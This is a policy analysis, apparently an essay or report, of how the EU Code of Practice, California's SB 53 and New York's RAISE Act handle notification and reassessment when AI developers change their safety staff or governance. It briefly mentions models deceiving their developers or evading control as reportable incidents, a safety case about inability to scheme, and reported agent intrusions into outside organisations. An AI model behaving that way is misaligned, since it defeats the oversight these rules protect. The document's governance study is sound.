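# Notification and reassessment duties for internal changes under AI laws and frontier safety frameworks

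## What counts as an internal change, and what a rule can require when one happens

Companies that train the most capable AI models work under a few recent rules about severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. The main text in the European Union is a voluntary Code of Practice. California has a statute, SB 53, and New York has another, the RAISE Act. The larger developers also publish their own risk policies. Much of this material covers how to test a model, how capable it may become before it needs extra safeguards, and when a company may release it. The rules are much less clear about whether a company must notify anyone outside, or reassess its safety conclusions, when it merges teams, replaces executives or moves the power to stop a release from one committee to another.

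A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to write rules for internal changes. A developer has a 40-person group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The group finds that a new model gives little real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and the developer starts selling the model because of that finding. Six months later the group no longer exists. Some of its members have left, others write product code, and the manager who could have delayed a release works elsewhere. The model is still on sale, and its parameters haven't changed.

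The test scores are as good as before, but the company's conclusion that the model was safe enough to sell also depended on its staff. They were to retest the model when outsiders found better ways to prompt it, read alerts about misuse, and restrict or withdraw the model if they had the authority. The people who did this work have left those roles. They may now do the same work inside the product teams, in which case little has been lost, but outsiders cannot tell.

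Safety engineers call the full argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's sketch, which is only an illustration, the setting includes an AI assistant that monitors how customers use the model and passes suspected abuse to a member of staff. The developer must write a new safety case once it has used up its allowances for a year of better prompting and tooling and for a set amount of further training. Both allowances concern what the model can do, so this rule would not require a new safety case if the member of staff left and was not replaced.

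Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers mostly write safety cases for the moment of release, whereas in aviation or nuclear power a safety case runs from early design to decommissioning. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are one part of the evidence. They also suggest that more capable systems have more need of a safe organisation around them, and disagree with earlier work which, as they read it, treats arguments from a company's culture as relevant only to weak systems.

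There is a good reason to side with them. While a model is too weak to do serious harm, the developer can base its safety argument on that weakness, which doesn't change when staff leave. For more dangerous models the argument has to shift to safeguards, as Buhl and colleagues also expect, and people have to run the safeguards. This is still reasoning from engineering practice. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work at all, and how much a given reorganisation adds to the risk from a model already on sale has to be inferred.

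Outsiders are badly placed to make that inference. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its overseers. The argument covered use inside the company, but the reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Without that account, later readers could not judge whether a reorganisation had changed any of these. Audits of organisations might supply the missing information, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, says they are not common.

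### Internal changes

An internal change is a change in a developer's safety staffing, its governance or who holds its responsible posts, while the model stays the same.

Staffing means how many people do the safety work, what skills they have and which team they are in. Governance means who decides and who oversees. It changes when the head of product takes over the final say on releases from a safety committee, or when a board stops receiving risk reports. A responsible officer is the named person or post that answers for carrying out the company's risk policy. This changes when the officer resigns or the company gives the job to someone else. The invented company changed its staffing and governance at the same time, and if the departing manager also answered for the policy, its responsible officer changed too. A well-known real example is OpenAI's 2024 dissolution of its Superalignment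 team, which worked on how to control future systems more intelligent than people.

The condition that the model stays the same matters because existing rules cover changes to the model far more fully. A developer that retrains a model or gives it new tools will usually have to reassess the risk, regardless of any changes to its staff.

### Telling someone and looking again

A rule can impose two kinds of duty when an internal change happens. One is notification, which means telling a regulator or the public about the change. The other is reassessment, which means re-examining whether a safety conclusion, or the process that produced it, still holds.

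New York has a notification duty that does not require developers to reassess whether their models are safe. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires a large developer to file a statement that includes the names of three contact people, and to renew it when the information changes materially. If a contact leaves, the company may well have to file again.

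By contrast, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the operative part of SB 53, a large developer must review its risk policy at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A company that reviews the policy, finds it satisfactory and changes nothing has no new version to publish and need not tell anyone outside what the review found.

Notification and reassessment are each weak alone. A regulator that hears only that a team has closed must work out the consequences itself, usually with less information than the company has. A reassessment that the company keeps private depends on who carries it out, and in the 40-person case the people best able to judge whether the old conclusion still holds are the ones who left.

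### Four kinds of trigger

Every such duty needs a trigger, the event or date that sets it running. There are four main kinds:

- An event: the executive who answers for the risk policy resigns, and the company must report the vacancy within a fixed number of days.
- A document: the company edits its published policy, and must publish the new version with its reasons.
- A date: a year has passed since the last review, so the company must carry out another.
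- An incident: someone is hurt after a model escapes its developer's control, and the company must report it.

Suppose the invented company released its model in January and closed the group in July. A yearly review counted from the release would not examine the closure for six months. An incident trigger may never apply, and if it does, the harm will already have happened. Under the two state laws, reportable incidents include an injury after a loss of control and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but not the closure of a group. A document trigger applies only if the closure requires the company to edit its policy, which depends on whether the policy mentioned the group.

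Of the four triggers, only the event trigger can attach to the closure itself. Its drafter has to choose between a list of events and a general standard. A list is clear, but it can omit something a company does. A general standard requires the company to act when it has good reason to think that its safety arrangements no longer work, but the company is the first to judge whether it has such a reason. The European Code has a standard of this general sort.

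Events inside a company can serve as triggers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample policy for developers to adapt. Under it, the developer runs a quick round of tests before giving new teams access to a model. The same kind of trigger would work when a team is closed.

### Posts, persons and resources

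Rules about a company's insides also differ in what they attach to.

A rule about posts requires that a certain job exist, sometimes with conditions on who may hold it. One way to satisfy the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is to give the monitoring of risk management to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. If that executive resigns and an equally independent one starts the next day, the company still complies.

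A rule about persons is tied to a named individual, so a resignation matters even when a successor is ready. New York's list of contacts works this way, although the contacts answer official inquiries and may have no part in deciding whether a model is safe.

A rule about resources covers what the people in the posts have to work with. The Code lists staff, money, information and computing power, and signatories undertake that their management bodies will oversee how these are allocated. Nuclear regulation has an older version of this idea, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of a plant's safety culture look at the resources the plant allots to safety. *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 proposal that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case for safety, cites these reviews and suggests that AI companies might have to supply similar evidence.

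If the invented company had kept the head of its evaluation group but cut the group's staff from 40 to four, rules about posts and persons would not apply, because the same person would still hold the same post. Only a rule about resources would apply, and that is the hardest kind to write, since somebody has to say how many evaluators are enough. If the company had instead kept all 40 staff but taken away the head's power to delay a release, a rule about resources would not apply. A rule about posts would, but only if its text described the powers of the post as well as its title.

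### Frameworks and their readers

A developer sets all this out in its framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call this a "frontier AI framework", and the European Code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework". Companies use their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework applies to the whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. It typically sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, the safeguards that must follow, and who is responsible for each step. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, so the document covers how the company is organised as well as its tests.

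Staff are supposed to work from the company's safety framework. Regulators read it to see what the company has committed to do, and both state laws require the company to publish it on its website, where researchers and journalists can compare it with what the company does. The EU AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy from each company that relies on the Code.

Frontier safety frameworks often contain little about governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The median score on risk governance, which includes decision-making, oversight and audit, was 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. Eight of the 12 scored zero on having an executive risk officer. A zero may mean only that the framework doesn't mention one, so some of these companies may still have such an officer. But a company could then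 lose that officer without editing its framework, and a rule triggered only by edits to the framework would not apply.

### Who must hear, and which rules bind

Three public bodies come up repeatedly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The California Office of Emergency Services, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as the state's "public safety and emergency management agency", receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, houses a new office for the RAISE Act. That office can make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could later require more than the statute now lists.

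SB 53 is binding law. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The RAISE Act will be binding from 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for large developers.

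The AI Act is binding law, but signing the Code is voluntary. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models began on 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, points out that a company may show that it complies with the Act without relying on the Code. A signatory is a company that has signed the Code and relies on it to show compliance.

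A framework starts as a company's own promise, but California gives it legal force by requiring a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes. New York's Act uses the same words. If the invented company's framework had promised a standing evaluation group, closing the group could have been a violation. A promise made only in a blog post would not have this legal force. However, the company may rewrite its own framework. Under both statutes as written, it could remove the promise and then close the group, so long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

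## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code details duties that the EU's AI Act states only in general terms. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires only providers of models with systemic risk to test them, report serious incidents, protect them from cyberattack and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

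None of these articles requires a company to report on its safety staff or lines of authority. A provider that closes its evaluation group does not have to give notice under Article 52, because the model has not changed. Article 55 could still apply, since a company that can no longer monitor for misuse may have stopped mitigating that risk, but the article does not specify when an internal change amounts to such a failure. The Code sets out more specific duties.

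### What signing does, and who has signed

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance by other methods.

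Commentators differ on how much protection that is. *AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, describes a presumption of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act reserves its presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, the technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and lets providers only "rely on" a code. The narrower reading fits the Code better, because its opening objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow every measure during a reorganisation and still breach Article 55, or depart from a measure and try to show that it complied some other way.

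In April 2026 the Commission's list of signatories named 28 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to this report. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. The chapter's chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, so it probably has no practical effect for most of the 28.

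A company that hasn't signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for such companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed or to comply with the chapters another way. So a non-signatory may have to explain arrangements similar to those in the Code, but it has no five-day deadline for sending a revised framework and no set date for reviewing one. The Code would not require Meta, for example, to tell the AI Office if it moved the final say on releases from one executive to another.

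### Enforcement since August 2026

According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission cannot enforce the rules until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The fines are for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement. Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory cannot be fined solely for updating its framework late, but the lapse could help the Commission argue that the company was failing to manage risk under Article 55.

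The first formal requests for information went out in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. None of the requests is reported to concern a company's staffing or governance.

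The Code appears to be unchanged since its publication on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was still hosting the July 2025 wording in late August 2026, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an interpretive report published on 28 October, describes the measures on responsibility and resources as they stood then. The chairs had asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, such as every two years, which would put the first review around July 2027.

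### When the AI Office hears of an internal change

Under the Code, an internal change reaches the AI Office only if it meets the conditions of three linked measures about the framework. No measure is headed "notification of organisational changes".

Measure 1.1 sets out what the framework must contain. Besides risk thresholds and safeguards, the framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk (point 3) and how it updates the framework, including how it decides that an update is final (point 4).

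Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update the framework "as appropriate", so that the information listed in Measure 1.1 is "kept up-to-date". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so signatories have less discretion than the phrase suggests. Each update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. For example, if the framework says a safety committee can stop a release, and the company gives that power to the head of product instead, the company must correct the framework.

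Measure 1.4 then requires the company to give the AI Office unredacted access to the update "within five business days" of its being confirmed. The glossary that Samwald and colleagues attached to the chapter defines a confirmed document as one that "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", which are the developer's own. The five days therefore run from the company's approval of the new text, not from the reorganisation.

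Suppose the invented company from the opening section closes its 40-person evaluation group on 1 July 2026. Its lawyers redraft the framework over the summer, and the executive committee approves the new version on Monday 5 October. The company meets the five-day deadline if it gives the AI Office access by Monday 12 October, more than three months after the group closed. It may still have broken Measure 1.3 by leaving the old description in place all summer, but Measure 1.3 sets no specific deadline for correcting it. Its only phrase about timing, "without undue delay", applies to updates that follow a Framework assessment, the formal review described below.

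A signatory must confirm its first framework no later than four weeks after its Article 52 notice and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. The Code could have set a similar external deadline for updates, such as 30 days from the change that made the old text inaccurate.

A reorganisation can also abolish the body that the framework requires to confirm updates, such as a safety committee. No body can then confirm the update reporting the abolition. The company would presumably have another body approve the new text, but the Code does not cover this case.

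How much reaches the AI Office also depends on how the company wrote its framework. Measure 1.1 calls for a "high-level description" of the company's processes and a description of how it allocates responsibility, but not for names. A framework can state that the chief risk officer monitors the risk process without naming the officer, so the text remains true when someone else takes over the post. A long vacancy is harder to judge, since the framework would describe a responsibility that nobody was carrying out. I would count that as out-of-date information, but a company could reply that the allocation hasn't changed and that it is recruiting.

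Some organisational detail also reaches the AI Office through the Model Report, the document in which a signatory justifies releasing a particular model. Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain how the company decided to proceed, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the access and other resources the company gave its internal evaluation teams. For the invented company, the January report would have described the 40-person group's resources, and the AI Office would not learn that those resources were gone until the company next updated the report.

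Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore tell the AI Office about a new allocation of responsibility without publishing anything, unless another law required publication.

### Four responsibilities and a presumption

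The description in the framework has to match an actual arrangement, and Commitment 8 sets out what the arrangement should be. It requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation" and lists four. A company may spread them in whatever way suits its structure. Measure 8.1 also describes one structure that, where it is appropriate for the risks, the Code presumes to be sufficient:

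| Responsibility | What it covers | Who holds it in the presumed structure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research, product or similar business, with duties passed down to operational managers |
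| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk processes, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product or other business that may produce the risk |
| Assurance | Advising the board or an independent body on whether the risk processes are adequate | A suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate |

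Small and medium-sized companies can meet lighter versions of these conditions. For example, one member of the board may take primary responsibility for oversight.

The structure makes business heads responsible for the risks they create and has someone outside the business check them. Moving safety engineers into product teams does not conflict with that, since heads of product are supposed to own the risk. Moving evaluators there may conflict with it, because the executive who supports and monitors the process is also responsible for conducting risk assessments. If the evaluators report to the head of product and the chief risk officer is no longer in charge of the assessments, the company no longer follows the presumed structure, even though it still has a chief risk officer.

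A company that leaves the structure at first loses only the presumption. It has not necessarily broken Measure 8.1, which only requires clear responsibilities, suitably allocated. But if the AI Office asks a question, the company can no longer answer by pointing to its organisation chart and has to argue that the new arrangement works as well. Because nobody granted the presumption in advance, nobody withdraws it, and the company does not have to announce that it no longer qualifies. The AI Office would find out through an updated framework or by asking.

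It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will read these conditions. The European Commission's interpretive report concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the measure most in need of clarification, and it gives companies a detailed checklist. It relies on the ordinary methods of EU law, including reading provisions so that they have practical effect. On that approach, a company would find it hard to justify having a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to the evaluators. The report does not amend the Code, though a recital of the Code asks signatories to read the chapter together with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

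Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies (the board and the top executives) oversee the allocation of resources, which must be appropriate for the risks. The measure sets no minimum number of staff or ratio of safety spending to research spending, and it does not require a company to tell anyone when the allocation falls. If a company cuts its evaluators from 40 to four, compliance depends on whether four is appropriate for the model's risks, and the management bodies that oversaw the cut will be the first to judge that.

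Setting no minimum number of evaluators is defensible. Four might be plenty for a company with one modest model, and a fixed minimum could soon be out of date as companies automate more of the testing. It is harder to justify requiring no notice of a large cut. A duty to report, say, a halving of the evaluation staff would not define how many evaluators are adequate, but it would let the AI Office ask whether enough remain while the former staff can still be found.

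Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, and some of its example indicators are relevant to reorganisations. They include incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. A company need not adopt any particular indicator, but they would be useful evidence. If a company merged teams and its annual survey then showed a sharp drop in the share of safety staff who feel able to object, the company would find it hard to argue that the merger had changed nothing.

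### The Framework assessment

The Code's main requirement for signatories to reassess their own processes is the Framework assessment in Measure 1.3. A signatory must carry one out every 12 months, counting from the date it put the model on the market, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the adequacy of the framework, or the signatory's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined".

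The phrase "will be" matters for reorganisations because companies plan them in advance. A company that decides in May to close its evaluation group in July, and can foresee that nobody will then do the work, has reasonable grounds in May. Read this way, the Code requires an assessment before the closure in serious cases, while the people who understand the tests still work there. The word "materially" limits the duty, and so does letting the company judge whether it has reasonable grounds. A board that honestly believes the product teams will do the testing just as well has no reason to start an assessment early.

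The assessment has two parts. In one, the company assesses whether the processes in its framework are appropriate for the risks, given how it develops and sells its models now and expects to over the next 12 months. In the other, it assesses whether it has followed the framework. It must record any failures to follow it and the reasons for them, identify the measures needed to keep following it, and draw up remediation plans where there is a risk of future failures.

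The company need not send the assessment to the AI Office, because Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates. If the assessment leads to an update, the company must make the update without undue delay, and the changelog should give the reasons. If the assessment finds no problems, the AI Office will not learn the result unless it asks.

Measure 1.3 gives three examples of reasonable grounds: a material change in model development that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable, serious incidents or near misses that suggest the risks are unacceptable, and a material change in the risks of at least one model, for instance because "safety and/or security mitigations" have become less effective. None of the examples mentions a departure, a merger of teams or a change in who makes decisions, but the list is not exhaustive, so other grounds can also count.

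### Does weaker governance count as a weaker safeguard?

Internal changes are arguably closer to the list than they look. Under the glossary, "systemic risk mitigations" consist of safety, security and governance mitigations, and the governance mitigations are in Commitments 1 and 7 to 10, including Commitment 8 on responsibilities and resources. So a company that takes away its chief risk officer's independence has weakened a mitigation in the Code's terms, and the example about mitigations becoming less effective would seem to apply.

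The wording of the example counts against this, because it refers to "safety and/or security mitigations" and leaves out governance. The Code uses a broader term elsewhere, for example in Measure 1.2, where signatories undertake to implement "systemic risk mitigations" throughout a model's life. When a text defines a broad term and then uses a narrower one, the usual inference is that the narrower meaning was intended, and I think that is right for the example itself.

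However, the phrase about safety and security mitigations is less decisive than it appears, because it follows an "e.g." inside an example. The test is whether something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. In the opening recital, signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing the effectiveness of their systemic risk mitigations, a broad term that includes governance. Another recital calls for a purposive reading focused on assessing and mitigating risk. Recitals do not create duties, but they help to interpret unclear ones.

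The drafting history also supports treating governance as a safeguard. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists drafts from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes separate drafting groups for "Technical risk mitigation" and "Governance risk mitigation", so the drafters presumably saw oversight and responsibility as ways to reduce risk. But the same division may explain the narrower phrase "safety and security mitigations". That phrase corresponds to what the technical group produced, so the example could come from that group's work.

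The number of commitments is a poor guide to whether the Code's governance duties weakened between drafts. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' existing practices with the third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments. The final chapter has ten. Drafters may have merged commitments rather than dropped them, so the lower number does not show that a duty on internal changes disappeared.

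A company often won't need to settle the definition of a mitigation, because staff operate the safety and security mitigations that the example in Measure 1.3 names. The Code's own examples of safety mitigations include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and giving access first to vetted users, and people have to act on the alerts and vet those users. The appendix on security explicitly lists "the use of a security team" to watch for alerts of malicious activity and respond to breaches. If a company disbands that team without a replacement, a security mitigation has become less effective on any reading, and the example applies.

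The adherence half of the test supports an assessment even more directly. If the framework commits the company to having a standing group retest each model every quarter, and the company closes the group and stops the tests, the company is no longer following its framework. That is a reasonable ground for an assessment whether or not governance counts as a mitigation. However, this argument depends on what the company promised. A framework that requires only that "appropriate personnel" retest the models is much harder to depart from.

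### Reopening the case for a particular model

A Framework assessment reviews the company's processes and doesn't by itself make the company reconsider whether a given model is safe enough to sell. The company does that under Measure 7.6, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification in its Model Report.

The consequences are much heavier. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever the conditions for an update are met. The company has to:

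1. identify the systemic risks of the model;
2. analyse each of them, which includes testing the model;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The company must send the AI Office the updated Model Report, with a changelog, within five business days of its own approval of the report. A company acting in good faith may supply an interim version for up to 15 business days. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding but need not describe the resources of the evaluation teams.

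The example grounds in Measure 7.6 again concern models and their use: new capabilities, new tools, new integrations, incidents, and advances that cast doubt on the original tests. The last example is the broadest because it also covers developments that "for other reasons" suggest the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An internal change such as staff departures could qualify if the assessment had relied on the people who left, as the invented company's did.

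Under Measure 7.2(2), every Model Report must state "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold. The occurrence of one of those conditions is another listed ground for an update, and a more precise one for companies and the AI Office to apply. A developer could therefore include a condition about its own organisation. The invented company's report might have stated that its justification would lapse if fewer than eight trained reviewers were reading biological-misuse alerts for more than 30 days, or if no executive outside research and product had the power to restrict the model. Closing the group would then have met a condition in the company's own report, and the company would have had to carry out a full risk assessment.

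Companies have a reason to avoid writing such conditions, since each one limits what management can do later. But Measure 7.2(2) requires them to include those that are reasonably foreseeable. People leave AI companies and teams close often enough that a developer whose safety argument depends on human monitoring can hardly call the loss of the monitors unforeseeable. If the justification relies on staff but the listed conditions mention only the model's capabilities, the list is incomplete, and the AI Office could raise this when it reads the report. I find this the most promising way for the Code to cover internal changes, because it needs no amendment or strained reading, only a regulator that asks for it.

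Even when Measure 7.6 applies, the deadline is loose for a change like closing the evaluation group. A company that deliberately changes the model must complete the new assessment before it makes the change available. Closing the evaluation group doesn't change the model, so the company need only finish the assessment "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. It can keep selling the model in the meantime, unless it already has reason to think the risks are unacceptable.

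### Why the six-monthly update misses internal changes

Measure 7.6 also sets a date trigger. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. That might be expected to pick up a reorganisation within half a year. It usually won't if the model stays the same, since a company may skip the update when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. (Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances are what its setting allows it to do, such as using tools.)

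The exemption will normally apply to internal changes, as defined at the start, because they leave the model as it was. I doubt that cutting human oversight would count as changing a model's affordances where the staff who left were reading logs and had no part in approving what the model did. One could argue otherwise because an appendix lists the "level of human oversight" under the heading of affordances and other sources of risk. But the heading covers more than affordances, and the appendix's example is the degree of a model's autonomy.

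Companies also don't have to send the update if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. The six-monthly cycle covers only a company's most capable models, so an older model drops out once the company has moved to better ones, even if millions of people still use it.

The exemption may matter less in practice, because developers often retrain their leading models or give them new tools, and then the six-monthly update is due. The update must contain all the information required by Measures 7.1 to 7.5, including the resources of the evaluation teams, so the AI Office could compare successive updates and notice that a team had shrunk. But a company that changed only its staff would not have to send anything.

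### What the Code requires of evaluation teams

Appendix 3.4 comes closest to a rule about safety staff. Teams that evaluate models must combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk, such as biology for a model that might help to make a pathogen. The appendix suggests qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method that experts have reviewed or widely use;
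- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

The company must also give the team adequate access to the model, information about its training and past results, computing power, engineering support, staffing and time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

On paper, Appendix 3 would stop a company from giving the tests to four junior engineers with only a week to run them. But it applies to the evaluations in a full risk assessment and does not require the team to exist between assessments. Measure 1.2 states that the lighter tests signatories must run throughout a model's life "need not adhere to Appendix 3". The hypothetical company could close its group in July and hire a qualified team, or engage an outside one, when the next full assessment fell due. If it engaged outside evaluators, it could rely on their assurances that they had enough staff.

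Those lighter tests wouldn't detect the closure of a safety team either. A company decides when to run them, and the Code suggests triggers such as elapsed time, the amount of training and a change in who has access. A signatory could add such a closure to its triggers, but the tests would then run on an unchanged model and would most likely produce the same scores.

Between assessments, signatories must still monitor their models after release (Measure 3.5) and put appropriate resources into tracking and reporting serious incidents (Commitment 9). A company that closed the group responsible for this work and let the work lapse would be failing to follow the Code from that day on, but the AI Office might not know.

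### What the AI Office can find out by asking

The AI Office can find out about internal changes through Article 91, which lets it make binding requests for the information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq, these requests must state their purpose and identify the information required. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation and to supply this information on request. A decision to close an evaluation group or transfer the power to stop a release seems to be a key decision. So the AI Office could ask each signatory once a year to list every such decision since its last Model Report.

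Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this sort of access isn't enough. She says a model's safety depends on providers' choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her argument is about safety judgments, but it also applies to reorganisations, since changing who makes those judgments can change the judgments. Her claim about disclosure is a little too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of key decisions and hand it over, though she is right that they need not volunteer it.

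The AI Office might also hear from staff. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, and Mätzler reports that the office has since launched a whistleblower tool. If a company closed an evaluation group, the group's members would know which tests had stopped and could report this through the tool the same day, months before a revised framework was due.

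## California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on publication, whereas under the European Code companies send most information privately to a regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. An analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

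The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Most of the duties that could apply to an internal change are in section 22757.12. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI legislation, contains the full text of the law, including its whistleblower chapter.

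### What the framework must describe

Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Item 6 is revisiting and updating the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". Item 9 is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

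Item 9 doesn't list specific practices. A safety committee, a chief risk officer or general supervision by a senior executive could each qualify, and the company need not state how many people do the work or who they are. In item 6, the word "any" suggests that a company need not have criteria for updates but must describe those it has. A company could write there that it will revisit the framework whenever it closes a safety team or changes who can stop a release. It would then have to do so, because it must comply with its framework. This voluntary commitment is the closest SB 53 comes to an event trigger for internal changes.

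An earlier version of the bill required a safety protocol that described matters such as testing procedures "in specific detail", according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive summaries of the bill. Legislators replaced this with a requirement to describe an approach, so a court would have some difficulty interpreting the law to require specific detail.

A company that describes its governance in more detail in its framework takes on more duties, though a general description probably also satisfies item 9. For example, two companies might each have the same kind of 40-person evaluation group. One writes that "senior leadership oversees implementation with support from qualified staff". The other writes that a standing evaluation group, separate from the product organisation, retests every released model each quarter, and that the head of the group may delay a release.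 If both companies close their groups, the first company's text is still accurate, but the second company must edit its text or break its promise.

### "Material modification"

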